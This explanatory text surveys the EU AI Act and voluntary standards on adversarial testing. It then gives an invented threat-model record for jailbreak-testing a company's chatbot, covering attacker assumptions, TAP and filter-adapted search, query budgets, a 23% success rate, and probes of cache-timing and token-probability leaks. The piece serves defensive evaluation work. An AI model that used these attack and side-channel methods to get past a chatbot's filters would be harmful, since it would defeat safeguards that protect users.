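The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. Article 15, which does not apply yet, requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to resist attacks including adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article specifies which attacks to test, a query budget or a passing score.

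The other main documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them:

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy and AI Risk Management Framework | Shared terms for attacks, and a process for managing risk | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, including risk assessment | Voluntary standard with optional certification |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Voluntary standard |
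| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI, including testing before release | Voluntary standard, though it uses the word "shall" |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Safety tests of chatbots, with and without jailbreaks | Voluntary industry benchmark |

A company could follow all of them and still test its chatbot with a weak attack, so a claim of compliance doesn't replace a threat model.

### A threat-model record for a hosted chatbot

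The record below is for an invented evaluation of a company's chatbot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, with its system prompt and output filter switched on |
| Attacker's goal | A usable answer to any of 200 listed harmful requests |
| Architecture, weights and training data | Unknown to the attacker |
| Defence | Design of the filter known, exact settings unknown |
| System prompt | Known in full |
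| Randomness | Controlled by the company |
| Output | Text only, without the model's reasoning |
| Permitted actions | Sending messages from up to 20 accounts, but no fine-tuning |
| Query budget | 1,000 per request |
| Computing power | Eight GPUs for one week, and a named attacker model |
| Attacks | Repeated sampling of the plain request, TAP, and a search adapted to the filter |
| Check on the attacks | The same attacks on the chatbot without its filter |
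| Scorer | A language model, with people checking every recorded success and 200 random failures |
| Result | At least one success for 46 of 200 requests (23%), with a 95% interval of 18% to 29% |

The evaluator lists possible leaks separately. The attacker receives anything on the list marked as assumed.

| Possible leak | Treatment | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and filter design | Assumed | The attacker had both from the start |
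| Token probabilities and logit bias | Tested | The service rejected both settings |
| Prefix cache shared between accounts | Tested | In 500 probes, no reported cached tokens and a mean time difference of 0.1 ms (95% interval −0.8 to 1.0 ms) |
| Check on the cache test | Tested | Repeated prompts from one account came back 40 ms faster, so the test could detect a hit |
| Timing by a co-located tenant | Not tested | The company states that it uses dedicated servers |
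| Stolen weights and physical access | Excluded | The result doesn't cover an attacker who has either |
| Test requests seen by the company | Assumed | The evaluator will replace all 200 before the next test |

The 95% interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of requests, but not the chance that somebody invents a better attack. A shared cache would have exposed customers' messages but wouldn't have changed the 23% figure, because the attacker already had the system prompt. If the company starts returning token probabilities, the evaluator will have to rerun the attacks with that output included.
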